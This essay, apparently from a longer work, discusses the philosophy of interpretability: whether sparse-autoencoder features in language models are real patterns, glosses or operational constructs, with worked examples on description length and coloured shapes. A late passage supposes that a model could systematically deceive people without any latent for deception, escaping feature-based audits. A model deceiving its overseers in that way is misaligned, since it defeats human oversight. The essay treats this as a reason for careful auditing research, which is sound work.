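His example is the string 0110111001101110. One model of it is "01" repeated eight times. This model is 2 bits long (ignoring the instruction to repeat) and gets 10 digits wrong, so if each correction adds one bit, the total is 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and 2 corrections, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16. Repeating "01101110" twice, which he doesn't list, reproduces the string exactly and takes only 8.

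But suppose we care half as much about mistakes and count each correction as half a bit. The first model's total is now 2 + 5 = 7 bits, less than the 8 bits for the perfect one. The string and the number of mistakes each model makes are the same as before, and only how much we care about mistakes has changed.

### Levels of description

Dennett's other main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two on stays as it is, and all other cells will be off. Anyone who applies this rule patiently enough can predict the grid's future without error.

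There are also much quicker ways to predict it. An arrangement of five cells called a glider reappears a little further along the diagonal every few ticks. Another arrangement, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. The basic rule involves no motion, since no cell ever moves. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict what a large configuration will do without working out the state of every cell, though the prediction may be wrong if stray debris gets in the way.

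One could even build a computer out of gliders and eaters and program it to play chess. Dennett cites an estimate of around 10 trillion cells for a version that can also copy itself. An observer who realised what the pattern was doing could predict its next state by thinking of a good chess move and working out which cells stand for it, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Cells, gliders and chess moves are all real on Dennett's view.

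### What lies behind a pattern

Other philosophers agreed with Dennett that we can predict behaviour well by attributing beliefs, but disagreed about why this works. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also exists in a cleaner form as structures in the brain. On his view, the mind is like the program that printed the six frames, which starts with a perfect bar code and then adds noise.

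Dennett replies with another set of frames, which he made in almost the opposite way. He started with black dots clustered loosely around five positions, without sharp edges, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave them all the colour of the majority. Edges gradually appeared, and the result looked a lot like bar code, although he hadn't made it from a perfect bar code. The two sets still differ in exactly where the edges fall, which one can see by looking closely, but Dennett argues that it can be reasonable to describe both as bar code.

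This is close to the disagreement about atomic features. Peng and colleagues make a Fodor-like claim about activations when they postulate that each one really is a sum of a few atoms. If they are right, a clean set of variables underlies the various dictionaries. If activations are more like Dennett's second set of frames, a dictionary with crisp latents might still describe them well, but there would be no equally crisp variables for it to match.

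Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better than beliefs that people would stop believing in beliefs, at least when doing science. Dennett accepts that a more detailed description will predict more, but the most detailed one, the bit map, is too cumbersome to use. Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett thinks Rorty therefore can't explain why belief talk works better than astrology. People can win bets by predicting what others will do from their beliefs, but they can't get rich by betting on astrological predictions.

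Donald Davidson's view is the closest to Dennett's, but they differ in a way that matters for features. For Davidson, two good ways of ascribing beliefs to someone are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks two good interpretations can disagree more deeply. He imagines Brown and Jones interpreting a woman called Ella. Each predicts her behaviour well overall, but they disagree about some important cases, and each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett holds that if neither can find a pattern in these failures that would improve his interpretation, there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs Ella really has.

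Dictionaries can differ in both ways. The last section described dogs either as "animal" plus "dog" or as a larger amount of "animal" plus "dog minus animal". These two descriptions are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, because a formula converts either into the other without loss. A narrow dictionary and a wide one are more like Jones and Brown. The two dictionaries leave different parts of the activations unexplained, so generally no formula can convert one into the other without loss.

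### Dictionaries as descriptions of activations

Philosophers have applied Dennett's test to AI, but mainly to what networks learn about the world. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that a network understands a system to the extent that it contains a compact internal model of the system's real patterns and can use this model to predict new cases. A network that only memorises its training data would not understand the system in this sense. *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, an MIT Press volume, also addresses understanding in large neural networks. One of its editors, Tyler Millhouse, discusses the volume in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). Within interpretability, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses description length as a criterion for dividing up a network's parameters. Applying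 the test to dictionaries of activations, as below, is a reconstruction of what a real-patterns view of features would be, and should not be attributed to Dennett or Freeborn.

The activations are the data, and a list of every number in them is the bit map. A dictionary is a pattern description, and its reconstruction error is the noise. The size of the description depends on the dictionary's width, which sets how many directions to store, and its sparsity level, which sets how many latents to use at a time.

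Some invented numbers show how a dictionary could pass the test. An activation with 4,096 entries takes 32,768 bits to write out at 8 bits per entry. Suppose that a dictionary with 65,536 latents describes it using 50 of them. It takes 16 bits to say which latent is active and perhaps 8 to give its strength, so the description takes 50 × 24 = 1,200 bits. Suppose also that it accounts for 85% of the variance, which is about what Ognev and colleagues' separate dictionaries achieved. Someone who wants the exact activation then needs to know the errors too. Because the errors are smaller than the original entries, they take roughly 1.4 bits less each, or about 27,200 bits altogether. The total is about 28,400 bits, which is 13% less than the bit map. (The dictionary itself contains about 268 million numbers, but if it describes a billion activations, this adds only about 2 bits to each.)

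So this dictionary would describe a real pattern, but most of an exact description would still be noise, as with a frame in which a quarter of the dots are wrong. Someone who can ignore the noise needs only 1,200 bits instead of 32,768. The test is also fairly easy to pass. Google's twelve dictionaries for the same Gemma layer could all pass it, and so could descriptions that don't involve sparse latents.

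A dictionary can still fail to compress the activations it describes. Suppose an analyst makes the dictionary so wide that every recorded activation gets its own latent. Each activation then has a perfect description with only one active latent, but storing all the directions takes as much space as storing the activations. Dennett considers the same trick for his frames, which one could call A to F and send as single letters instead of 900 bits each. But a system that could name every possible frame would need names as long as the bit maps.

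### Three colours and three shapes

In an example from Smith's essay on the strong feature hypothesis, a model represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour (red, blue or green) to a direction for the shape (circle, triangle or square). One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them are active for each item. Another has nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle", and only one is active at a time. Smith worries that an SAE with too many latents could memorise the nine combinations instead of learning the six parts.

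Suppose that the six directions each have length one and are at right angles to each other, and that all nine combinations are equally common. Both dictionaries then reconstruct every activation exactly. They also need the same number of bits to say which latents are active. Choosing one of three colours takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and so does choosing one of three shapes, and

log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17

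So the two dictionaries are equally accurate and use the same number of bits per item. The smaller one takes less space to store because it has six directions instead of nine, but the larger one uses one latent per item instead of two. If each active latent adds a penalty of λ, the larger dictionary's total penalty is λ per item instead of 2λ. Any positive λ therefore favors the larger dictionary, provided that the analyst has allowed nine latents.

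With a fixed limit instead of a penalty, the best result depends on the settings as follows (ignoring the SAE's fixed offset):

| Width | Active latents allowed | A dictionary that does as well as possible | Average error, as a share of squared length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | Three colours and three shapes | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | Nine combinations | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | Either of these | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | "Red square", "red circle or triangle", and the same for blue and green | 1/6 |

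The last row is the strangest because, with only six latents and one active at a time, neither of the original dictionaries can be used without large errors. Keeping the six parts and using just one at a time would lose half of every activation's squared length, but merging some of the combinations reduces the loss to a sixth. "Red circle or triangle" seems like a silly feature, and nobody would have thought of it by looking at the shapes, but it results from requiring a description in this format.

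On the real-patterns view, "red" and "red circle" are both real features of this model, and there is no further question about whether it *really* has six features or nine. Our interests determine how much we mind storing another direction, using another latent or making a larger error. Once we have settled that, how well a dictionary does doesn't depend on our interests. For example, preferring colours and shapes doesn't make the six-latent dictionary exact with one active latent. Some dictionaries are bad however we weigh storage, active latents and error. If we replace "red" with a random direction, we have to store and use just as many latents as before and get larger errors.

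A realist could object that the model has six features because it adds two directions together, and that the nine combinations are an artefact of how we describe the result. But we know how the model produces the activations only because Smith describes it. From the nine activations alone, we couldn't tell whether the model had added two parts or looked up one of nine stored vectors.

We could tell more if the strengths varied. Suppose some of the red circles are vivid red, so that "red" has strength 2 while "circle" still has strength 1. The six-latent dictionary describes these activations exactly. The "red circle" latent points equally in both directions, so its closest approximation to (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), an error of 10% of the squared length. Varying strengths are part of what Peng and colleagues mean by richness, and this is why their theorem requires it. If activations are rich and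 all the theorem's other assumptions hold, the atomic dictionary beats its rivals across a wide range of penalties. A realist and a defender of real patterns would then usually recommend the same dictionary. They would still disagree about whether an extra latent for "red circle", like the word "sidewalktree", was a feature or a mere abbreviation.

The result also depends on which items occur. Suppose that all circles are red, all triangles are blue and all squares are green. A dictionary with three latents describes everything exactly, with one latent active and 1.58 bits per item. The six-latent dictionary needs twice as much storage and twice as many active latents, and takes 3.17 bits if we name the colour and the shape separately. It is therefore worse for these items however we weight these three measures. But if someone shows the model a red square, and the model again adds the two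 directions, the six-latent dictionary describes the activation exactly, while the three-latent dictionary misses at least half of its squared length, even if all three latents can be active.

Real text is probably somewhere in between. If those three combinations make up 90% of the items and the other six share the rest equally, an efficient code needs about 2.15 bits per item, about one bit less than naming the colour and shape separately. If we add latents for the three common combinations to the original six, the average number of active latents falls from 2 to 1.1. So besides choosing the penalty, we have to decide which texts we want to describe and whether we care about rare ones as much as common ones. An auditor worried about unusual situations may reasonably want a different dictionary from someone who wants a quick summary of what a model does on ordinary web pages.

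### Stricter criteria

Many realists will find this too permissive, because almost any regularity seems to count as real if it saves a few bits. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to keep Dennett's basic idea without accepting an enormous number of real patterns or letting an observer's tolerance for noise decide which ones are real. McAllister (2026) quotes and criticises their 2007 definition in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* The definition has two main requirements.

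A real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that it supports predictions about data beyond those in which someone first noticed it. It must also be *indispensable*, meaning that it allows a more economical description than the bit map and that no simpler real pattern gives the same predictions. Ladyman and Ross measure economy by logical depth, roughly the amount of computation needed to produce the data from a very short description.

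Projectibility rules out latents that only fit the activations in the training set, such as one that memorises a single activation and is no help with the next. In the world where all circles are red, the "red circle" latent makes good predictions on similar items, but bad ones as soon as there are red squares. So an analyst who claims that a latent is projectible needs to test it on texts that differ from the training texts in relevant ways. Ladyman and Ross count a pattern as projectible if it supports predictions from any perspective that someone could physically occupy, so it doesn't matter whether anyone collects the unusual texts. This makes projectibility less dependent on a particular analyst's interests, but much harder to establish.

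Requiring features to be indispensable would remove redundant latents. If all nine combinations of colour and shape occur and the six-latent description is simpler, we don't need "red circle", because "red" and "circle" together predict everything it predicts. If only three combinations occur, we should remove the separate colour and shape latents instead. The answer is less clear for a dictionary that has a latent for dogs and another for each breed. A long list of breeds could replace "dog", but predicting things about dogs from the list would take more computation, so "dog" may be indispensable.

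"Simpler" can mean several things. The six-latent dictionary requires less storage, but the nine-latent one requires no addition. Ladyman and Ross avoid having a different answer for each observer by choosing a single measure, logical depth, for everyone. This is a good way to make the definition precise, but someone who cares about storage or the number of active latents could ask why logical depth should decide what is real. McAllister, who rejects all criteria of this kind, also regards the indispensability requirement as a pragmatic choice.

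Millhouse (2021) instead asks how hard it is to *interpret* a physical system as having a certain pattern. He argues that if the pattern is really there, a short program can compute a faithful interpretation. According to a summary by Geometry Matters, the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. As an example of a pattern that isn't real, Millhouse told the Santa Fe Institute about researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They did this to warn neuroscientists about reading too much into their data.

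An SAE latent does quite well on the first part of this test, because the encoder's weighted sum and threshold are a very short program compared to the model. One could instead train a large separate network to find consent in a model's activations. If it succeeded, the network itself might be doing most of the computation needed to recognise consent, and Millhouse's criterion gives us a reason to be suspicious of it.

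But the interpretation also has to connect the latent's strength to what the latent is about. If a latent is active for words starting with S except "short" and a few hundred others, each exception makes the interpretation longer. Feature absorption therefore makes a latent a worse example of a real pattern, but not a worthless one. Polysemantic neurons are poor examples for a similar reason, because we would also need to look at other neurons to tell what is in the input.

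Millhouse's criterion doesn't determine whether we should prefer colours and shapes or combinations of them. "Red circle" is active exactly when "red" and "circle" both are, so a program that interprets the activations one way needs only a few extra steps to interpret them the other way. Millhouse wants to preserve the flexibility of Dennett's account, so he need not see this as a problem. His criterion is good at excluding far-fetched interpretations, and usually leaves more than one sensible one.

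### Real patterns in language models

A recent debate about linguistics raises the same issues for actual language models. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, argued that language models can teach us about language but don't make linguistic theory obsolete. They used Dennett's idea to explain how the neat structures in linguists' theories relate to the messy systems that produce language. In their reply to 25 commentaries on the article, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they hold that a linguistic structure can be a real pattern in both people and language models, and can really explain what they do, even if no single mechanism in the brain or the network corresponds to it.

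In one of the commentaries, *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. Futrell and Mahowald report that the commentary also suggests they have Dennett's account somewhat backwards. In the Game of Life, a very simple rule produces complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald use a simple theory to describe a complicated underlying system. They reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in the head always corresponds to a belief, but beliefs are still useful for predicting what people will do.

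Futrell and Mahowald seem to be right about this. Dennett's test requires only that the pattern allow a shorter description, not that the underlying system be simple. Even in his frames, the actual dots are messier than bar code. It is harder to say where the patterns are, and for language models this is partly a question about vehicle and content. Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of human language because they can capture its modal structure, roughly what is possible or necessary in it and not just what people happen to have said. On this view, the pattern is in the language, and the model is a description of the language. As with consent, evidence that a model has learned the pattern doesn't show that there is a matching latent. Anyone who claims there is one has to show that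 it helps describe the activations.

Another commentator, the philosopher Raphaël Millière, likes the real-patterns account but thinks Futrell and Mahowald underestimate what mechanistic interpretability can do. He hopes it will let researchers test in detail which algorithms language models use for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald share some of his enthusiasm, but they expect researchers to find things like shared structure between related constructions rather than a circuit that exactly implements a textbook rule. Researchers can detect such shared structure by changing part of a network and observing the effects. Futrell and Mahowald also warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find structure that isn't there, a worry much like Millhouse's.

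A real-patterns view doesn't rule out what Millière hopes for. Two proposed algorithms may match on every sentence researchers have tried but differ on new ones, just as the three-latent and six-latent dictionaries differ on red squares. In that case, an experiment can show that one is better. But each algorithm may instead be right about some sentences that the other gets wrong, and there may be no way to combine them into a better one that is still simple enough to use. Futrell and Mahowald say that we may have to get used to "shades of gray", which could mean either that our experiments aren't good enough yet or that, as with Ella's beliefs, there is nothing more to find out.

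## Deflationary views: feature talk as a tool of description

On the real-patterns view, a model can have many good descriptions, and each describes something that is really there. Deflationists accept that some descriptions are more useful than others, but doubt that calling the features in them real adds anything. People have reached this position by arguing that every pattern is as real as every other, that what a feature is about depends on what we want to explain, that much of a model's knowledge has no corresponding features, or that a feature is just whatever a certain method produces. Each argument challenges a different claim about features, and one can accept some of them without the others.

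### Is every pattern real?

McAllister argues that nobody can sort the patterns in data into real and spurious ones, so we should regard them all as real. He is writing about science in general rather than neural networks. His starting point is that we can write any data as a sum:

data = pattern + remainder

The pattern can be any string of numbers of the right length, because the remainder is just the difference between the data and the pattern. We can therefore split the same data into pattern and remainder in infinitely many ways. Calling the remainder "noise" only means that we aren't interested in it at the moment.

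His main example is the height of the sea around the world. Oceanographers find an ellipsoid in the measurements, with the sea about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, and attribute it to the Earth's rotation. They also find large hills and valleys, with the sea about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly spread, which makes gravity vary. Much smaller differences, such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, are due to things like tides, currents, wind and salt. The smaller patterns fit the measurements more closely than the ellipsoid does, but they take longer to describe. Researchers can treat the hills and valleys as noise when they study the Earth's rotation, but not when they study gravity.

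An SAE splits an activation in the same way, into a reconstruction and an error. Google's twelve dictionaries for one layer of Gemma give twelve splits, and a dictionary of random directions would give a thirteenth, with a larger error. On McAllister's view, all thirteen have an equal claim to reflect something in the model. He thinks this completes the real-patterns view rather than refuting it, but its effect is deflationary, because if every possible feature is real, we learn nothing about a feature by being told that it is real.

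A defender of real patterns can reply that a real pattern has to shorten the description of the data and, on stricter versions of the view, also hold in new data. McAllister rejects both criteria. He thinks a criterion can't depend on our choices if we are to use it to learn what the world is like. For example, we can't require real patterns to have less than 10% noise, because we have no reason to think this threshold matters except to us.

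He then argues that a pattern never fails to appear in new data, since we can always describe the new data as that pattern plus noise. If a pattern had 5% noise in the old data and has 40% in the new data, we have only learned that it is noisier than we thought. His argument against compression is that how much a pattern shortens a description depends on what else is in the data. Suppose some structure in the world causes pattern P, while nothing causes pattern Q. P may give the shorter description in one experiment, but we could rearrange the other causes so that they hide P and happen to make Q fit better, even though the structure still produces P as before.

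The coloured shapes in the last section show that McAllister is right about this. The model always adds a colour to a shape, but if only certain combinations occur, the shortest description uses combined latents. Compression on one set of texts can therefore mislead us about how a model produces its activations.

But this is not much of a problem for Dennett. He asks whether a pattern is real *in some data*, so we should expect the answer to change with the data, and he already accepts that our tolerance for noise is up to us. His test also excludes the random dictionary without an arbitrary threshold. In the last section's invented example, describing an activation with 50 latents took 1,200 bits. Random directions are nearly at right angles to any given activation, so even the best 50 would capture only about an eighth of its squared length. Recording the errors would then take about 400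 fewer bits than recording the activation itself. With the 1,200 bits for the latents added, the full description would be about 800 bits longer than the bit map.

McAllister also argues that the world causes all of the data and must therefore cause every component of them, including the noise. Astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the lines that atmospheric ozone added to their measurements. Elizabeth Griffin later used the same lines to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

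This is a good reason to look for structure in noise, but it doesn't show that every component has a cause. The world can cause a total without causing each of the parts we choose to divide it into. Suppose the sea's height at three places is 5, 7 and 6 metres, and we choose the digits 9, 1 and 4 from someone's phone number as our pattern. Subtracting these leaves a remainder of −4, 6 and 2. If the sea rises by a metre everywhere, the phone number stays the same and the remainder becomes −3, 7 and 3. The ellipsoid would disappear if the Earth stopped rotating, but no change to the tides, the wind or the Earth would change the phone number.

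### Labels as glosses

Even if a latent picks out something real in a model, its representing the Golden Gate Bridge, say, may not be a further fact about the model. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan (2018) defends a view of this kind about the brain. She thinks that representational vehicles are as real as genes, but denies that any special relation between a vehicle and the world determines what the vehicle is about.

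Her simplest example is an adding machine. A *realization function* groups the machine's physical states into the types that matter for what it does, and these types are the vehicles. An *interpretation function* then assigns a number to each vehicle, such that the states for n and m cause the machine to enter the state for n + m.

Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, applies the same idea to vision. One mechanism takes the light intensities at points in an image and computes how quickly the intensity changes from place to place. Her "theory proper" includes this calculation, the structures that carry it out, and the correlations between those structures and the animal's normal surroundings. According to Egan, these are enough to explain why the animal usually sees correctly. A scientist who says the mechanism represents edges is adding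 a *gloss*. The gloss connects the calculation to the scientist's original question of how animals see objects. It can also help people keep track of a complicated process, or fill in for a part of the theory that nobody has worked out yet.

A much-discussed example is the state of a frog's brain that makes it snap at passing flies. Philosophers have proposed that this state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing, which are normally present together. Egan thinks the best choice depends on whether we want to explain the frog's place in its environment ("fly"), how the process helps it survive ("food") or how its visual system works ("small dark moving thing"). Our choice also determines what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the state misrepresents the pellet if it means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

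We can treat the label on a latent in the same way. The theory proper would include the encoder's weighted sum and threshold, the kinds of text on which the latent is active, and the effects of changing an activation along its direction. Suppose a latent is active on text in Arabic script, and the model has seen hardly any Persian, which uses nearly the same script. The labels "Arabic language" and "Arabic script" fit the latent's past activity about equally well. The first better helps explain why the model replies in Arabic, and the second how it recognises the text. If the latent is active on a page of Persian, that activation is an error under the first label and correct under the second. On Egan's view, there is no further fact about which label is right.

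Egan still requires a label's content to fit the correlations, so "French" would be a bad label for this latent whatever we wanted to explain.

### Does training determine what a latent is about?

Many philosophers want something more objective than a gloss. Correlation alone won't provide it, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) acknowledges. *The Concept of Representation in ML* connects this difficulty to Fodor's disjunction problem. If both flies and pellets cause the same state in the frog, we need a reason to say the state means "fly" rather than "fly or pellet".

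Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* and a later reply to Egan, looks for the reason in the history of the behaviour. Suppose a rat sets off from place L, finds food and becomes more likely to take the same route again. While it was at L, a certain cell in its brain was firing. The cell's activity correlates with being at L, but also with a little black dot on the floor there and with the angles between things the rat can see. Shea argues that the route led to food because the rat was at L, not because of the dot or the angles, so being at L caused the rat to learn the route. The cell therefore represents L. Similarly, frogs survive because they eat flies, not because flies are black. Shea compares this to weighing an object. The object's volume may correlate with its mass, but its mass tips the scales, whatever we are trying to explain.

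Shea admits that this leaves some things unsettled, such as whether the frog's state means "fly" or "flying nutritious object". Orlandi (2026) argues in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that this indeterminacy doesn't help Egan much. If we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. This seems right, since a hill can be real and independent of us even if nobody can say exactly where it ends.

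Language models also have a training history that could play this role. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection. Training changes the weights to reduce prediction error, so one can say that reducing this error is their function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also considers using training history to determine which outputs count as successes. In pre-training, success is correctly predicting the next word, while in later training it may be producing an answer that gets a high score from a second network trained to imitate human reviewers.

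It is less clear that this history would give latents the contents we usually ascribe to them. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that it is hard to find a function in pre-training that involves the world and not just text. It discusses Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's suggestion that later training may supply one, because people then want the model's answers to match the facts. In pre-training, our imagined latent presumably helped the model because an Arabic word really was likely to come next. A theory like Shea's might therefore give it the content "an Arabic word is likely to come next", which is neither of the two labels we considered. That answer would be objective, but finding it would take evidence about training, which researchers don't usually consult when labelling a latent.

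These theories are also of limited use in the debate about features because they explain what a vehicle is about only once we know what the vehicles are. Training reinforced the model's weights, and an analyst trained a dictionary afterwards, so the model that represents coloured shapes has the same history whether we describe it with a latent for "red circle" or with separate latents for "red" and "circle". A history might favour separate latents if later layers had learned to use colour without shape, but we would have to study those layers to find out.

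### Are the vehicles any more objective?

Egan's own account has the same gap, because she is a realist about vehicles. Someone could accept everything she says about labels and still believe that a model has one privileged dictionary.

Caitlin Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that this combination is unstable. Neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with something of interest, such as a flash of light. They provisionally treat the signal as representing the flash, then keep revising their ideas about both the signal and its content. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too important in this process to be a mere gloss. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles too or a realist about both. William Ramsey (2021) similarly argues in *Defending Representation Realism* that deflationary views either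 misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no representations.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the correlation between the signal and the flash is an objective part of the theory but is not yet content. A provisional label can help a scientist find a vehicle without being part of the final explanation. SAEs fit her view well, since the training loss does not refer to meaning and the latents exist before anyone labels them. But analysts still have to choose a width and a sparsity level. If they choose the dictionary whose latents are easiest to label, content has influenced what they count as vehicles, much as Mace and Roskies say.

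Oron Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, doubts that even the mathematics is independent of content. An electrical gate might output a high voltage if at least one of its two input voltages is high. It computes OR if high voltage means "true", but AND if low voltage means "true", because the output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir imagines connecting the gate to touch sensors on a robot arm, and argues that what the voltages represent determines which of the two functions explains the arm's movements. This matters less for a language model's basic arithmetic, because engineers have specified which numbers the model computes. But it could matter when a researcher describes a group of latents as computing "A or B", because the researcher is assuming that activity rather than inactivity is the signal.

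Williams and colleagues are willing to be pragmatic about the vehicles too. They criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating one of these levels as the correct one, and they think interpretability researchers should do the same. Feature splitting then need not be a sign of error. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, make predictions and intervene, which may depend on whether we want to control a model's outputs or detect deception. Being pragmatic about which parts to study doesn't imply that the parts are unreal, just as biologists who choose to study molecules don't imply that cells are unreal.

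### Knowledge without features

Smith argues against the strong feature hypothesis by pointing to what a list of features would leave out. The argument draws on another essay by Dennett, "Styles of Mental Representation", which distinguishes explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet can stand for a price. It represents something tacitly if it is disposed to behave in the right way but has no part that stands for that thing.

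Suppose a chess program has an internal picture of the board. It still has to find a legal move on the internal board, which is almost the same problem as finding one on the real board. An internal list of rules wouldn't be enough either, because the program would also need to apply them. At some point it must do the right thing without looking up how. A network might therefore always move its knights correctly because of many small circuits and rules of thumb, and have no feature for how knights move. Similarly, we wouldn't necessarily expect to find the categories of music theory in the head of a brilliant musician who can't read music.

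One of Smith's examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Researchers can read some of its evaluations of positions from the network. But suppose AlphaZero chooses one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the first move led to better positions on average. Something in the program must record the chosen move, but the reason for the choice is the search as a whole, and there may be no smaller part that represents this reason.

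These examples suggest that circuits may sometimes be more fundamental than features. Smith suggests that features could be by-products of circuits, although researchers often think of them as the parts that circuits are made of. Even where there is a feature, it may not explain much. If we find a latent for Arabic, we still don't know how the model recognises Arabic. It might use only the alphabet, or it might use grammar as well.

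Smith also argues that some explicit variables, such as the loop counter, wouldn't fit into a catalogue of meanings. Some latents also seem to mean different things in different contexts. Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most suggested they had more specific roles. Smith adapts Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use and concludes that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary between circuits.

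None of this shows that features don't exist, and Smith grants that there is abundant evidence that models represent many interesting things explicitly, including the direction that makes them more or less likely to refuse requests. The chess example is less worrying for language models because AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls on the network. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and uses the example only to prove that tacit computation is possible.

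It is also hard to show that a particular piece of knowledge is tacit. If an analyst finds no latent for how knights move, the knowledge may be tacit, or the dictionary may be too small, or the model may represent the rule explicitly in a form other than a direction. And a realist could accept that models have tacit knowledge, because there might be one correct list of a model's explicit variables even if it omits some of what the model knows.

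So Smith's argument is best understood as deflating the catalogue of features rather than the features in it. This still matters for safety, because a model could systematically deceive people without having a latent for deception, just as many animals behave as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible without representing that goal. An auditor could then search a complete list of the model's features and find nothing wrong.

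### Features defined by a method

Defining features by a procedure also avoids disputes about what they really are. In the purest version of this view, a feature is whatever we get by training an SAE of a given width and sparsity on given activations. Two dictionaries with different latents then don't contradict each other, because different procedures produced them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* defends a similar operational use of "representation" as important for engineering, but warns against drawing stronger philosophical claims from it without further argument.

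Barez and colleagues come close to this view when they advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition" rather than the true features. They also discuss what it means to understand a network mechanistically, which they call the ontology question. If researchers call a feature a "borzoi detector", after the dog breed, the label may partly reflect their own choices. Researchers also choose a level of description, such as how a circuit moves information between tokens or a simplified version of its weight matrices. Several mechanisms may therefore fit the same causal evidence.

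The pure version makes it hard to say that a method has made a mistake. For example, the latent for words starting with S isn't active on "short". Barez and colleagues treat feature absorption as a failure and call the missed words false negatives. But if a feature is whatever the SAE produces, we should say that the SAE has successfully found the feature "starts with S, except for 'short'".

Researchers detect absorption by comparing the latent with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum trained on labelled examples to recognise words starting with S. If the probe responds strongly to "short" and the latent doesn't, they check whether another active latent has a direction similar to the probe's. If so, that latent has probably absorbed the missing case. This comparison relies on a concept, "starts with S", that the researchers had before they trained the SAE.

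An operationalist can recognise such mistakes with a more demanding procedure. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature is enough to produce the concept, and whether the feature's effects are specific to that concept. A latent can fail these tests even if the SAE that produced it was trained perfectly.

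If a dictionary passes every test in the procedure, an operationalist can't say that it divides the model up in the wrong way, since on that view there is nothing beyond the tests for it to get wrong. But Barez and colleagues describe an SAE as a proxy for the model and warn that it may contain features and circuits the model doesn't have. They also ask whether dictionaries are identifiable, meaning that training recovers the true features, if there are any. Neither worry would make sense if features were just the output of a method.

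Barez and colleagues are therefore not pure operationalists. They use an operational definition so that research can continue while the question of what underlies it remains open. This seems wise, especially for audits. As they point out, failing to find a deception circuit in the proxy doesn't show that the model has none, and adopting a definition under which the proxy can't miss anything wouldn't make the model safer.

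### Where deflationists and Dennett disagree

Deflationists and defenders of real patterns can agree about the result of every experiment and about which dictionary is best for a given purpose.

One disagreement is about whether a feature exists before anyone trains a dictionary. On Dennett's view, "red" was already a real pattern in the activations, because it allowed a shorter description of them. A pure operationalist has to say there was no feature until someone applied the method. McAllister would say the pattern was already real, but he would say the same about the digits of a phone number. Other deflationists may accept that the activations determine which descriptions would be shorter, including descriptions nobody has thought of. They then agree with Dennett about vehicles, because this is all he means by calling a pattern real. Smith's argument is also compatible with Dennett's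 view, since a model that always moves its knights correctly has a real pattern in its behaviour even if there isn't one in its activations.

The other disagreement is about content. Dennett thinks people really have beliefs because we can predict what they will do by attributing beliefs to them. By the same reasoning, if we can use the label "Arabic language" to predict efficiently when a latent will be active and what the model will do next, it is true that the latent represents the Arabic language, although "Arabic script" might be an equally good label. Egan can accept that the label makes these predictions possible. But she thinks the calculations and correlations explain the model's success on their own, and that the label is only a gloss that we use to summarise them for a purpose. So Dennett and Egan can agree about the latent, its causes, its effects and the usefulness of its label,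 and still disagree about whether the label states a fact about the model.

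## How far dictionaries of the same model agree

The three views differ on how much dictionaries trained on the same model should agree. If dictionaries approximate a privileged set of variables, as realists hold, they should agree more as they improve. On the real-patterns view, they should agree about the patterns that shorten descriptions the most, but even very good dictionaries may disagree about the rest. A pure operationalist has no reason to expect any particular amount of agreement, because different procedures define different features.

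### One base64 latent becomes many

The first well-studied disagreement was between dictionaries of different widths. Base64 is a way of writing any computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent was active on base64 strings, apparently on every token. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and their dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

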